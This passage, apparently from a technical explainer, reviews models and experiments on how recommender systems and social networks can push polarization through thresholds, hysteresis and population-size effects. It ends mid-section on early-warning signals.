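The number of people it takes to persuade someone can affect whether a majority changes smoothly or abruptly. *The effect of algorithmic bias and network structure* (Peralta, Neri and colleagues, 2021) compares several models in which everyone holds one of two opinions. In one, a person switches if a certain number of randomly selected contacts all hold the opposite opinion. People also sometimes switch independently of their contacts, which the paper calls noise. High noise keeps the population evenly split, while low noise allows one opinion to win a large majority.

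If everyone can influence everyone else, the number of contacts determines the type of transition. With a single contact, any noise keeps the population evenly split. With two to four, a majority grows continuously as noise falls, and with six or more, it appears in a jump.

In the paper's equations, if four contacts must agree, the even split becomes unstable when noise falls to 13.6%, and at 13.5% the population settles at 57% to 43%. If six must agree, the even split stays stable until noise falls to 6.8%, when the population jumps to a split of 86% to 14%. If noise then rises, the majority shrinks gradually to 76% at 7.5% noise, and above that level the population returns to an even split.

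These models represent a recommender as a filter that hides each disagreeing contact with a fixed probability. When people copy a single contact, the filter creates a threshold where none existed, but the transition is continuous. If 60% of people hold one opinion and the filter hides two thirds of disagreeing contacts, opponents make up 18% of the contacts a majority member sees and 33% of those a minority member sees. More people therefore leave the minority than the majority, and the majority grows. The effect is strongest when the filter hides two thirds of disagreeing contacts, and one opinion can then win a majority if noise is below 10%.

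When people follow the majority of their contacts, the same filter has the opposite effect and helps both opinions coexist. A strong enough filter also makes the transition abrupt, so Peralta and colleagues' phase diagram, which maps the stable outcomes at each combination of filtering and noise, contains both continuous and abrupt transitions. The abrupt transition is between an even split and a large majority, not between an even split and two polarized camps.

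Polarization requires the network to have two communities with few links between them. When people copy single contacts, each community can settle on its own opinion only if the filter is strong enough. When they follow majorities, this can happen without any filter, and a very strong filter may prevent it. Sparse networks make jumps less likely, and the abrupt transition disappears if people have fewer than five contacts on average.

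A platform can also favor one opinion by hiding the other more often. In *Opinion formation on social networks with algorithmic bias*, Peralta, Kertész and Iñiguez (2021) showed that this causes folds even when people copy one contact at a time. In their example, the filter hides 80% of disagreeing contacts on average, and two equally large communities hold opposite opinions. A difference of a few percentage points between the two hiding rates is enough to end the polarization and move the whole population to the favored opinion. Equalizing the rates afterwards doesn't bring the polarization back, because the new consensus is also stable at equal rates. If one community is larger or better connected, favoring the other's opinion can instead preserve polarization.

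### Which ingredients have evidence behind them?

Repulsion has some support from a 2018 experiment by Bail and colleagues, cited by Peralta and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization. But the legislature model requires much more than an occasional move away from opposing views. After a single encounter at a distance of 0.59, a repelled member moves on average about 30% of the way to the extreme on every issue. Macy and colleagues found that making the switch from attraction to repulsion very gradual weakened polarization but did not eliminate it, so the exact form of the rule matters less than whether repulsion is common.

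Several models share this assumption, which makes the result more robust but doesn't add evidence about people. *Preventing Extreme Polarization of Political Attitudes* (Axelrod, Daymude and Forrest, 2021) also assumes that similar people attract each other and dissimilar people repel each other. According to Brookings' *Reducing extreme polarization is key to stabilizing democracy*, low tolerance in that model leads to bursts of repulsion and rapid, extreme polarization, while moderate or high tolerance has the opposite effect.

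The evidence for party identity is more direct. *Putting the affect into affective polarisation* describes a field experiment in which citizens received letters telling them they had to register with a party to vote in an upcoming presidential primary. Those who came to identify with a party as a result voted more like its other supporters. This supports attraction within a party, but it doesn't show that people move away from the other party's positions.

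Grünter and colleagues motivate their model with confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports existing beliefs. Discounting distant views is consistent with that bias. But under their equations, the fold can occur only if people drift toward neutral when they reject a recommendation and sensitivity exceeds about 2.5, which means that a view half the opinion scale away has less than about 9% of its full effect. Neither condition follows from confirmation bias alone, but an experiment could test both by showing people positions at different distances from their own and measuring how far their opinions move.

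The evidence for group reinforcement is weakest for abrupt transitions without filtering. These require people to keep their opinion until six or more contacts agree on the other one, and Peralta and colleagues did not estimate this number from data. They note that people are influenced by both individuals and groups, and that both kinds of influence vary widely. A related effect appears in the model of Lu and colleagues, where a parameter controls how strongly legislators respond to existing polarization. Once it exceeds 1, some levels of polarization become tipping points between consensus and full polarization.

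Models in which people choose where to take part rest on firmer assumptions. Banisch and colleagues cite research showing that people's opinions on key issues remain fairly stable over long periods of online activity, and that social feedback influences how they behave on platforms. But the balance between approval and diversity, which determines whether the two outcomes can coexist, is untested, and the model assumes it is the same for everyone. Törnberg and colleagues also do not measure the costs at which their simulated society tips.

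Fitting a model to historical data does not show whether a change is reversible. Lu and colleagues accurately reproduced the polarization of each US Congress over 60 years by letting the benefit of polarization to legislators change over time. That benefit mostly grew, so the data provide little evidence about what would happen if it shrank. Macy and colleagues argue that tracking the level of polarization over time cannot reveal whether it is reversible, and they leave open whether changes to Facebook's news feed could reverse it. To test reversibility directly, researchers would have to reduce a suspected cause and check whether polarization falls along the same path it took as it rose.

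## How do personalization and population size move the threshold?

Many of the thresholds above come from equations for a very large population, in which chance averages out. In a smaller population, chance can affect the outcome, and whether personalization polarizes people can depend on how many of them there are. Several of the simulations described below contain only 100 to 500 people, so their results may not apply to a platform with millions.

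### A feed that remembers one person

De Marzo, Zaccaria and Castellano (2022), in *Emergence of polarization in a voter model with personalized information*, started from the plain voter model with two opinions, in which random copying eventually brings everybody to the same one. They then gave each person a personalized source, which stands for a feed. An update goes like this:

1. The model picks a person at random.
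2. With a fixed probability, the personalization probability, the person copies the opinion that the source shows. Otherwise, the person copies someone picked at random from the whole population.
3. The odds that the source will show the person's resulting opinion next time rise by a fixed percentage, the memory increment. This happens even if the person's opinion has not changed.

Every source starts out equally likely to present either opinion. With a memory increment of 1%, if someone has held one opinion 100 more times than the other, the source presents that opinion 73% of the time. With a difference of 200, it does so 88% of the time.

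The memory is essential for polarization. If the sources show opinions at random, they pull the population toward an even split, but each person keeps switching and no camps form. With memory, people can settle on different sides. Yet weak personalization makes the population agree sooner than no personalization would, because most of the sources end up reinforcing the majority opinion.

### Why a larger population polarizes more easily

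The outcome depends on whether a collective process or an individual one is faster. In the collective process, people copy the leading opinion more often, which tilts the average source toward it and increases the lead. In the individual process, each person's history moves by chance toward one opinion, and their source reinforces that opinion. If the average source tilts far enough before the histories spread apart, nearly all sources favor the same opinion and the population reaches consensus. If the histories spread apart first, the sources split between the two opinions and two camps can form.

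Population size affects only the collective process. One opinion takes the lead by chance, and its typical lead is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people. A single person's history drifts just as far in a population of a million as in a population of a hundred.

The lower the personalization probability, the larger the disadvantage the average tilt can overcome. The tilt grows exponentially at half the memory increment per update, while the spread eventually grows at that rate multiplied by the personalization probability. The tilt's growth rate is thus more than three times the spread's at a probability of 0.3, but only twice the spread's at 0.5. Weak personalization and a small population both help the tilt dominate. If personalization is strong enough or the population is large enough, the population polarizes.

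For personalization probabilities below one half, De Marzo and colleagues derived a population size up to which consensus is safe:

$$N_{\text{low}} = \frac{(1-p)^2}{p^2}\cdot\frac{m}{2}\left(1+\frac{p}{m}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $p$ is the personalization probability and $m$ is the memory increment, which must be small. With $m = 0.01$ and $p = 0.3$, the formula gives $5.44 \times 0.005 \times 31^{3.33}$, or about 2,550 people. At $p = 0.4$, it gives about 120.

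This is a cautious lower bound, because it requires even the person with the most contrary history to be moving toward the majority. In practice, a few people can hold out at first and join once the majority has grown. De Marzo and colleagues also give a refined condition that allows for this and agrees well with their simulations. Solving it for the same memory increment gives much larger critical sizes:

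| Personalization probability | Lower bound, 1% memory | Refined estimate, 1% memory | Estimate, very strong memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 330,000 | 20 million | 10,000 |
| 0.3 | 2,550 | 65,000 | 670 |
| 0.4 | 120 | 1,400 | 88 |
| 0.5 | does not apply | 52 | 16 |

In the last column, the source almost always shows whichever opinion the person has held more often. Stronger memory lowers the critical size and shortens the race. At a personalization probability of 0.4, the race takes about 900 updates per person with 1% memory and about six with very strong memory.

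A small simulation can show consensus where a larger one would polarize. A researcher who simulated 500 people at a personalization probability of 0.4, with 1% memory, would usually see them agree, and might conclude that this amount of personalization is harmless. But 50,000 people under the same rules would usually split, and the researcher would not discover this by repeating the small simulation, even a thousand times.

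Near the critical population size, only some runs reach consensus, and their share falls gradually as the population grows. De Marzo and colleagues call this gradual change a crossover.

### What happens if personalization is reduced again?

Once camps exist, a different condition determines whether they last. People whose source always shows the minority opinion can pick up the majority opinion only from other people. At a personalization probability of 0.3, they copy other people in 70% of updates, so their chance of picking up the majority opinion is 0.7 times the majority's share. They mostly keep the minority opinion if that chance is below one half, so a split can last if the majority is less than 71% of the population. At a personalization probability of 0.4, the limit is 83%, and from 0.5 upward any split can last.

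This condition implies hysteresis. Suppose that 5,000 people have polarized 60 to 40 at a personalization probability of 0.4, and their sources have become completely one-sided. Lowering the probability to 0.3 does not reunite them, although by the refined estimate a new population of 5,000 would normally reach consensus at that level. The split lasts until the probability falls below about 0.17. Removing personalization restores the plain voter model, where consensus is certain but takes a number of updates per person roughly as large as the population. A million people who each update once a day would need thousands of years.

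### More than two opinions

Iannelli, De Marzo and Castellano (2022), in *Filter Bubble effect in the multistate voter model*, allowed any number of opinions and calculated the threshold for sources with very strong memory. They call a population polarized if more than one opinion survives, so their result covers splits into two or more groups.

Their threshold goes to zero as the population grows, so any amount of personalization prevents consensus in a large enough population. But it falls very slowly. If the number of opinions is far below the cube root of the number of people, the critical personalization probability is about

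$$2\,(M^5 N)^{-1/8}$$

where $M$ is the number of opinions at the start and $N$ is the number of people. With 20 opinions, this gives 5.5% for a million people and 2.3% for a billion. Halving the threshold takes 256 times as many people.

In the model with two opinions and 1% memory, the lower bound on population size at a personalization probability of 0.1 is already about 10 billion, which is more people than exist. The mathematical result therefore doesn't imply that every large platform is past the threshold. How much it matters in practice depends on how quickly feeds adapt to their users.

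Whether this transition looks gradual depends on the measure. In Iannelli and colleagues' simulations with 20 opinions, the chance of consensus fell as personalization increased, and the drop became steeper as the population grew from 100 to a million. But the fraction of opinions that survived in polarized runs grew continuously with personalization. Their theory matched the simulations reasonably well when there were far fewer opinions than people, but it failed to predict how the threshold depends on population size when everybody started with a different opinion.

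In both voter models, anyone can meet anyone, and each source uses only one person's history. Real recommenders also use data from similar users, which may change the result. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a comparison of two such methods in a population without a social network. Matrix factorization contributed to polarization, but recommending what similar users chose did not, and it made people's clicks more diverse than having no recommender.

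### When the recommender chooses whom people hear

Personalization can also bring like-minded people together. *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization* (Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2019) adds this to a bounded-confidence model, in which opinions lie between 0 and 1. When two people meet, both move to the midpoint between their opinions if those opinions differ by no more than a fixed tolerance.

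The recommender makes two people less likely to meet the further apart their opinions are. The strength of this effect is called the algorithmic bias, and it is an exponent like the homophily exponent in Baumann and colleagues' model. At a bias of 1, a person is half as likely to meet someone whose opinion is twice as far from their own.

Sîrbu and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 500 people for each setting and measured the effective number of clusters, a count weighted by cluster size. Two equal clusters count as 2, while clusters of 80% and 20% count as about 1.5. Without bias, the population changed from two clusters to one at a tolerance between 0.25 and 0.3. Bias raised this threshold. At a tolerance of 0.32, everyone agreed without bias, but a bias of 1.6 produced an average of close to two clusters. At a tolerance of 0.35, extra clusters began to appear at a bias of 1.3. Above a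 tolerance of 0.4, the population always ended in one cluster.

The average number of clusters rises smoothly with bias, but each run near the threshold ends with either one main cluster or two, just as runs of the legislature model end in one of two states. The average distance between opinions also rises, mostly when the number of clusters does. At a tolerance of 0.25, though, the distance rises somewhat even while the number of clusters stays fairly stable, which is closer to drift.

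Bias slows consensus without any threshold. At a tolerance of 0.4, the time to reach consensus grew roughly as exp(bias^3.4). Sîrbu and colleagues plot a curve of this form as a visual guide, and it rises from about 95 interactions per person at a bias of 1 to about 4,900 at 1.6. Consensus slows because each useful meeting reduces disagreement in proportion to the distance between the two people's opinions, and a biased recommender mostly introduces people who already agree.

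Such slow convergence is easy to mistake for permanent fragmentation. In *From mean-field to complex topologies*, Pansanella, Rossetti and Milli (2022) ran the same model with 250 people but stopped each run after at most 100,000 rounds. A round has as many interactions as there are people. At a bias of 1.6 or more, they found many small clusters even at high tolerance. Sîrbu and colleagues had allowed up to 10 million rounds, and their populations always settled. The apparent threshold in the shorter runs is therefore due, at least in part, to the limit on rounds. Pansanella and colleagues argue that their result is still relevant because real debates also end before everyone has time to agree.

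They also tried sparser networks, in which people could meet only their contacts. The sparser networks made little difference at weak bias but increased fragmentation at strong bias.

### Small groups can also split more easily

Population size has the opposite effect in the bounded-confidence model. *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion polarization* (Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the same study, compared populations of 100 to 1,000 people. Near the threshold, the smaller populations were more likely to split, with or without algorithmic bias.

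Sîrbu and colleagues suggest that this happens because a small population starts with its opinions more thinly spread. A gap can then separate two groups whose opinions would have merged if more people had held views between theirs. In the voter model, however, a small population starts with one side further ahead by chance, which helps everyone to agree. A researcher therefore cannot correct for the size of a small simulation without knowing which rule people follow. In both models, transitions become steeper as the population grows, so a change that looks gradual among 100 people may be abrupt among a million.

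The threshold also depends on the starting opinions. When Sîrbu and colleagues removed moderate opinions around 0.5 from the initial population, consensus required a higher tolerance, and algorithmic bias raised the requirement further. *Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments* added media to the model and started it from a real Twitter network of Italian users who disagreed about footballers taking the knee at EURO2020. In that simulation, algorithmic bias instead reduced polarization.

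### Friends of friends

Some recommenders suggest people to connect with, which changes the network. Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026) studied this in *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* with an adaptive voter model. At each step, a randomly chosen person either replaces a contact with someone who shares their opinion, with a fixed rewiring probability, or copies a contact's opinion. The new contact can come from the whole network or, as with many platforms' suggestions, only from the contacts of existing contacts.

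Veider and colleagues varied the rewiring probability and the average number of contacts in simulations of 100 people, with 500 runs per setting. They measured fragmentation mainly by the size of the largest connected group. When new contacts came from the whole network, the size of this group showed a clear transition as rewiring increased, and at high rewiring the network separated into two camps of almost equal size. With friend-of-friend suggestions, the largest group shrank smoothly, starting at low rewiring probabilities. The network broke into many small echo chambers (defined in this study as disconnected groups of at least two people who all share an opinion), and many people ended up with no contacts.

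A likely reason for the smoothness is that a friend-of-friend link can never leave the group in which it starts, so a fragment that has broken off stays separate. Suggestions from the whole network can reconnect like-minded fragments, which then tend to gather into one camp for each opinion. The small population alone cannot explain the smoothness, since whole-network suggestions produced a clear transition among the same number of people.

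The change is smooth but irreversible. Once the network has fragmented, lowering the rewiring probability cannot reconnect the fragments, because neither copying nor friend-of-friend suggestions create links between them. Reconnecting them requires another source of contacts.

The effect was strongest in networks where people's contacts already tended to know one another. *Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation* (Perra and Rocha, 2019) similarly concluded that filtering may worsen polarization but that how social ties are organized is a key factor.

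### Similar opinions or shared contacts?

Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization*, modeled a recommender that suggests people based on how many contacts they share with a user, without using their opinions. Favoring people with many shared contacts more strongly increased polarization by encouraging separate communities. When the population included both people who move toward an opposing group after contact and people who move away from it, connecting users with few shared contacts moderated opinions.

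Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, placed that recommender at one end of a scale and one that considers only how similar two people's opinions are at the other. They varied the weight on opinion similarity and the strength of both preferences. They measured polarization as the standard deviation of opinions, radicalization as the average distance of opinions from neutral, and fragmentation as the number of disconnected groups.

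Opinions follow a version of the reinforcement model of Baumann and colleagues. In each round, a person's opinion shrinks toward neutral by 1%, but when people share a slight leaning, their contacts add about 3% to it. The loop gain is therefore about 3, so people move away from neutral whatever the recommender does. The recommender determines only whether they move to one side together or split.

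The network split at every weighting of opinion similarity and shared contacts once the preference for similar people was strong enough. When opinion similarity dominated, polarization appeared suddenly at a preference strength of about 1, where a person twice as far away in opinion is about half as likely to be suggested. The network usually separated into two groups of similar size. When shared contacts dominated, the threshold was higher. Polarization was also lower, because the network split into one large group and many small ones. The recommender of Santos and colleagues, which is the special case that ignores opinions, therefore also has a threshold.

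The change may be sudden partly because of the model's rule for opinions. A connected group settles at about 10 or −10 on the model's scale, so dividing it into two equal, isolated groups that settle at opposite ends raises the standard deviation from 0 to about 10 and leaves little room for a moderate split. Dantas Franco and colleagues cite earlier work by Holme and Newman in which the network itself fragmented through a continuous transition as like-minded people connected.

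Combining opinion similarity and shared contacts led to less radicalization than relying strongly on either. With a strong preference for similar opinions and a weak one for shared contacts, radicalization was lowest when opinion similarity had between half and three quarters of the weight. At those weights, two groups with different opinions stayed connected and moderated each other. One side took over when opinion similarity had less weight, and the groups separated and became more extreme when it had more.

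This is compatible with the finding of Veider and colleagues that friend-of-friend suggestions fragmented the network, because their recommender accepts a friend of a friend only if the two people already agree. The shared-contact signal of Dantas Franco and colleagues ignores opinions, so it can preserve links between people who disagree. When it was very strong, it also produced many disconnected groups.

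The existing network can matter more than the choice of signal. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems*, Cinus and colleagues found that the effect of contact recommendations disappeared or reversed in networks that were already segregated or where people mostly connected with others unlike themselves.

### Does the network split before opinions do?

Two populations can reach the same divided state by different routes. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) simulated 500 people who each followed about 15 others and moved their opinions toward the average of the posts within their tolerance. With a fixed probability, a person also stopped following someone they disagreed with and replaced them with someone whose recommended post they agreed with. The researchers compared a recommender that favors similar opinions with one that favors shared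 contacts, and varied the strength of influence and the probabilities of switching and reposting. They ran each of the 1,024 combinations 36 times.

The outcome measure, a pathway index, is high if the network segregates before opinions polarize and low if opinions polarize first. The order depended largely on how quickly people changed their opinions relative to how quickly they replaced their contacts. In one example with random recommendations and a rewiring probability of 0.025, opinions polarized first at an influence strength of 0.05. At 0.005, people changed their minds so slowly that they replaced their contacts first. When influence and rewiring were about equally strong, recommending similar opinions made populations more likely to segregate first.

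The index had two peaks, with a valley at about 0.6, when runs from all settings were pooled. This suggests two routes but does not establish a bifurcation, because the choice of parameter combinations affects how many runs fall into each peak. To find out whether the route changes abruptly, researchers would have to vary the ratio of influence to rewiring in small steps while holding everything else constant.

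Reposting, which spreads posts beyond direct contacts, had a clearer effect on the final state. Populations that segregated early almost always reached consensus in the end without reposting, but a substantial share polarized when it was allowed. Zhao and colleagues found that reposts made the push on people's opinions smaller on average but much more variable, and they argue that this trapped groups in separate positions.

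If the network segregates before opinions shift, a survey of opinions may show little change while people are losing contact with those who disagree. A platform would detect the segregation earlier by measuring who follows whom, when it can still recommend contacts across the emerging divide.

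## Have tipping points been observed on real platforms?

Researchers struggle to show that a real population has tipped because they can rarely vary the suspected cause and watch what follows. The strongest claim so far is based on surveys about friendship and politics, not on platform records. Experiments on platforms give better evidence of cause and effect, but they have tested modest changes over days, weeks or at most a few months.

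### Close friends and a sudden rise in polarization

Thurner, Hofer and Korbel (2025), in *Why more social interactions lead to more polarization in societies*, argue that polarization rises abruptly once people have more than a critical number of close social ties. Their model combines homophily with social balance, the tendency of people to avoid strained triangles, such as being friends with two people who hate each other. Petrova (2026), in *A computational model explains the sudden rise in societal division*, describes the steps:

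1. Each person holds a yes-or-no stance on several topics and has ties to a fixed set of other people. A tie is friendly if the two agree on most topics and hostile if they don't.
2. The model picks a person at random and flips one stance.
3. It recalculates the person's social stress, which is low when the person agrees with friends and disagrees with enemies.
4. If stress has fallen, the person keeps the new stance. If it has risen, the person usually goes back to the old one.
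5. Ties become friendly or hostile to match the new stances.

With few ties per person, small groups of friends share opinions, but the population stays mixed. Above the critical number of ties, the groups merge into two camps of about equal size, with opposite opinions and only hostile ties between them. The model also shows hysteresis, meaning that the number of ties has to fall far below the level at which the camps formed before they reunite.

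*The effect of social balance on social fragmentation* (2020) describes a related model that is also built on social balance and has a critical level of connection. Beyond that level, however, society in this model enters a different state, breaking up into many small groups that are hostile to one another.

Complexity Science Hub's *Researchers find possible cause for increasing polarization* (2025) summarizes the evidence Thurner and colleagues drew from existing surveys. In Pew Research Center data, the share of Americans with consistently liberal views rose from 14% in 1999 to 31% in 2017, and the share with consistently conservative views rose from 6% to 16%. In 30 other surveys of more than 57,000 people in Europe and the United States, the average number of close friends rose from 2.2 in 2000 to 4.1 in 2024. The researchers place the sharp rise in both measures between 2008 and 2010,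 when smartphones and social media were spreading.

### Does the rise require a threshold?

If the number of close friends really doubled within a few years, polarization could have risen just as quickly without any threshold. For example, if polarization were proportional to the number of ties, it would have doubled over the same period. Evidence for a threshold would have to include a period in which ties changed a little and polarization changed a lot, with much weaker responses before and after. Comparing countries where ties grew at different times and speeds might provide such evidence.

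The critical number is also uncertain. Petrova reports about five close friends for the simulations, whereas Complexity Science Hub puts the threshold between three and four close relationships and says the exact number still needs clarification. The difference matters because the measured average for 2024, 4.1, is above the lower range but below five.

When Thurner and colleagues added influencers to the model, by giving 2% of the simulated population extreme opinions that never changed, the jump became a gradual rise that began at about 4.5 ties instead of five. This is probably because the influencers exert a constant outside push, which brings some groups into a camp with fewer ties than they would otherwise need. Real societies have influencers, so the gradual version is probably more realistic. But if the model can produce either an abrupt or a gradual rise, a sudden rise in the survey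 data is weaker support for the model.

Polarization among political elites shows a different pattern. *Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026) reviews several analyses of friendly and hostile relations among members of the US Congress, which indicate that polarization increased steadily from 1979 to 2016. Much of that increase came before social media existed. Legislators are not the general public, and a steady rise doesn't rule out a threshold, but these data show no distinct change around 2008.

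### Did people really gain close friends?

Sociologists dispute the friendship data. Völker, Corten and Mollenhorst (2026), in *More social interactions, more polarization*, replied to Thurner and colleagues that the evidence "is not there". Górski, Vaccario and colleagues (2026), in *More connections, higher polarization*, agree that the surveys don't fully justify the claimed increase in close ties, and point to a long-running debate about whether people are losing friends in a "friendship recession". If close ties did not increase, the model doesn't explain the rise in polarization, though it may still be right about what such an increase would do.

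Górski and colleagues propose that acquaintances and other weak ties have multiplied instead. They argue that a strained triangle bothers people less when its ties are weak, so they have less reason to restore balance. In their account, status then has more influence on whom people like and dislike, which increases hostility between groups.

Parts of this argument have been tested on networks of students in Spanish schools. Networks with a larger share of weak ties had more triangles that fitted a status ranking, and networks with more of these triangles were more polarized. In a simulation calibrated to the schools, once people considered status more than twice as often as balance, polarization rose as status played a larger role.

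The school data show correlations across networks but don't track how any one network changes as its members gain weak ties. Górski and colleagues also measured polarization as the share of triangles with two or three hostile relations, while the Pew surveys measure how consistently people take one side across political questions. So their account is a plausible alternative to close friendship as a cause, but it hasn't been fitted to the same rise.

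Other mechanisms would produce the same correlation. In *Polarisation in increasingly connected societies*, Pham, Redner and colleagues (2025) modeled people on the left, in the center and on the right. Contact with a committed person can draw a centrist to one side, and committed people gradually lose interest and return to the center. In simulations of 100 people arranged in a ring, polarization increased with the number of contacts. Pham and colleagues note that the model doesn't yet make quantitative predictions. If contacts and polarization rose together, that would fit all three accounts, so we couldn't use it to determine which is right.

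### What happens when researchers change a feed?

Simulations that start from recorded clicks give some evidence of gradual narrowing. Wang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *Understanding the Information Cocoon*, tested seven news recommenders on data from Microsoft News and a Norwegian newspaper site. Over several rounds of recommendations and simulated clicks, most of them recommended a narrower and narrower range of topics, and clusters of readers with similar interests became more closed. This is drift in what recommenders show, but because the later clicks were simulated, the study is weak evidence of how real readers would have responded.

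Experiments with real users avoid that problem. The Facebook experiment on borderline nudity described earlier measured exposure and engagement, while the ones below measured political attitudes.

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tested two changes to users' feeds for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*) recruited more than 20,000 users of each platform and gave some of them a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw noticeably different content, but their political polarization did not change measurably. In an experiment with 23,377 participants, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*) reduced the amount of content users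 saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and none of eight attitude measures changed measurably.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people chose what to watch on a video site built to look like YouTube. The site used real YouTube videos and recommendations, which the researchers made either balanced or politically slanted. The slanted recommendations again had only limited effects on participants' policy opinions. The design included the user's half of the feedback loop, since people could follow or ignore the slant, but the exposure was short.

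Changing the feed had a clearer effect on hostility toward the other party. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder.

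We would expect a smooth response to a small change to produce effects of similar size in opposite directions. Such effects don't show how people would respond to a change ten times as large.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

An experiment on X found an asymmetry between switching the feed algorithm on and switching it off that looks, at first sight, like hysteresis. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active users in the United States (4,965 of them, according to Nature Asia) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Because some had previously used the chronological feed and others the algorithmic one, the researchers could test the effects of both switches.

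Gauthier and colleagues report that switching the algorithm on moved users' opinions to the right. Users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had little effect on opinions. Neither change had a detectable effect on which party people identified with.

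The likely mechanism is that the algorithm showed users more conservative posts and fewer posts from traditional news outlets, and led them to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that users kept following these accounts after the algorithm was turned off, so their chronological feeds still contained the activists' posts.

This helps explain why the earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found so little. Their participants had already used algorithmic feeds, and switching an algorithm off doesn't necessarily undo the effects of switching it on. Finding no effect from switching it off is therefore poor evidence that the algorithm never had one. But the studies were done on different platforms and in different years, so the X result can't establish that Facebook's algorithm once had a similar effect.

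Hysteresis in the strict sense requires two stable states under the same conditions. A list of followed accounts can produce the asymmetry without them if users follow quickly and unfollow slowly. Suppose a user can follow any of a fixed set of activist accounts. Each week, the user follows 20% of the remaining accounts if the algorithm is on, and unfollows 1% of those on the list if it is off. After seven weeks with the algorithm on, a user who started with none of the accounts follows 79% of them. After seven weeks with it off, a user who started with all of them has dropped only 7%. The list would eventually empty, halving about every 69 weeks, but the change would appear irreversible to someone who watched for only seven weeks.

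Users who had been on the chronological feed may also be easier or harder to influence than users who had been on the algorithmic one, and random assignment within each group doesn't remove this difference. A more direct test would switch the algorithm on and then off for the same users and follow them for a year or more. Removing the newly followed accounts for a random half of these users would show how much of the persistence comes from those accounts and how much from changed opinions.

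Opinions on current issues shifted in one direction by a few percentage points and did not split into two camps. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to change than the several weeks the experiment lasted.

### What a small effect leaves open

An experiment that tests only a small push may not distinguish a system that can tip from one that cannot. In the one-line equation with damping at 1 and no push, the opinion rests at neutral when reinforcement is 0.4 and can rest at 1.29 when reinforcement is 1.5. A push of 0.05 moves the opinion by about 0.08 in both cases. A push of −0.25 moves it by only 0.40 at the lower reinforcement, but by 2.9 at the higher one, across neutral to −1.64.

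A short experiment can also miss most of an effect. In a feedback loop with a gain of 0.5 per week, a constant push reaches 99% of its eventual effect within seven weeks, but with a gain of 0.99 it reaches only 7% in that time. An effect of 5 percentage points after seven weeks could therefore be almost complete, or about a fifteenth of what would follow if the push continued and the response stayed linear. Measuring attitudes several times during the experiment would help tell these cases apart, because an effect that is nearly complete has almost stopped growing.

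Even a longer experiment would change only the participants' feeds, and several thousand participants among many millions of users have almost no influence on what other people post or believe. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking gradually changes the supply of content because posters learn from it which messages will spread. An experiment that reranks existing posts for a small sample of users misses this effect.

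Suppose a new feed directly shifts each user's opinion by 2 points, and each user also takes on 90% of any shift in everyone else's average opinion. An experiment that changes the feed for a few scattered users would measure a shift of about 2 points, but changing it for everyone would produce a shift of 20 points because the users' shifts reinforce one another. If users took on more than 100% of the average shift, changing everyone's feed would push the population out of its old state altogether, but the small experiment would still measure about 2 points. To detect a collective threshold, researchers would have to change the feed for whole regions or largely separate communities and compare several strengths of the change.

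### Individuals can move while the population stands still

Even an accurate survey of a whole population can miss large changes. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) studies this in a model with anchored users whose opinions follow the same kind of weighted average as the news reader's in Rossi and colleagues' model. The recommender repeats whichever item has drawn the best response so far and tries a random one at regular intervals.

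The clearest case is the one without later exploration. The recommender picks one random item for each user at the start and shows it forever. The user's opinion then settles at

$$x_{\text{final}} = w\,x_0 + (1-w)\,u$$

where $x_0$ is the starting opinion, $u$ is the position of the recommended item, and $w$ is the share of the starting opinion in the final one. This share equals the weight on the starting opinion divided by one minus the weight on the present opinion.

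Suppose starting opinions and recommended items both follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the weights on the starting opinion and the present opinion are 0.02 and 0.8, then $w$ is 0.1. Final opinions also form a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.91, so surveys taken before and after would look much the same. Yet the root-mean-square change in users' opinions is 1.27, more than the original standard deviation, and about 46% of users have changed sides. With no anchoring, the starting and final distributions would be identical and half of all users would have changed sides.

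The example is extreme because the recommender assigns items without regard to users' opinions, so shifts to the left and right cancel out. A recommender that matched items to opinions would move people less. Lanzetti and colleagues also simulated 5,000 users whose recommender tried a new item every fifth step. The population shifted visibly toward the recommended content, but some users moved in the opposite direction.

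If a feed moves some people left and others right, the changes can cancel out in the average. Repeated surveys of different people may therefore not show them, even if the surveys are accurate for the population as a whole. The average difference between a treatment and a control group may not show them either. Interviewing the same people before and after reveals these changes, provided that researchers compare how much each person changed and not only the averages.

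### Would there be any warning?

A system that is approaching a tipping point often recovers more slowly from disturbances, because the forces that push it away from its resting state nearly balance those that pull it back. This also makes it fluctuate more widely and respond more strongly to small inputs. For a feedback loop with one variable,

$$x_{t+1} = g\,x_t + \text{noise}$$

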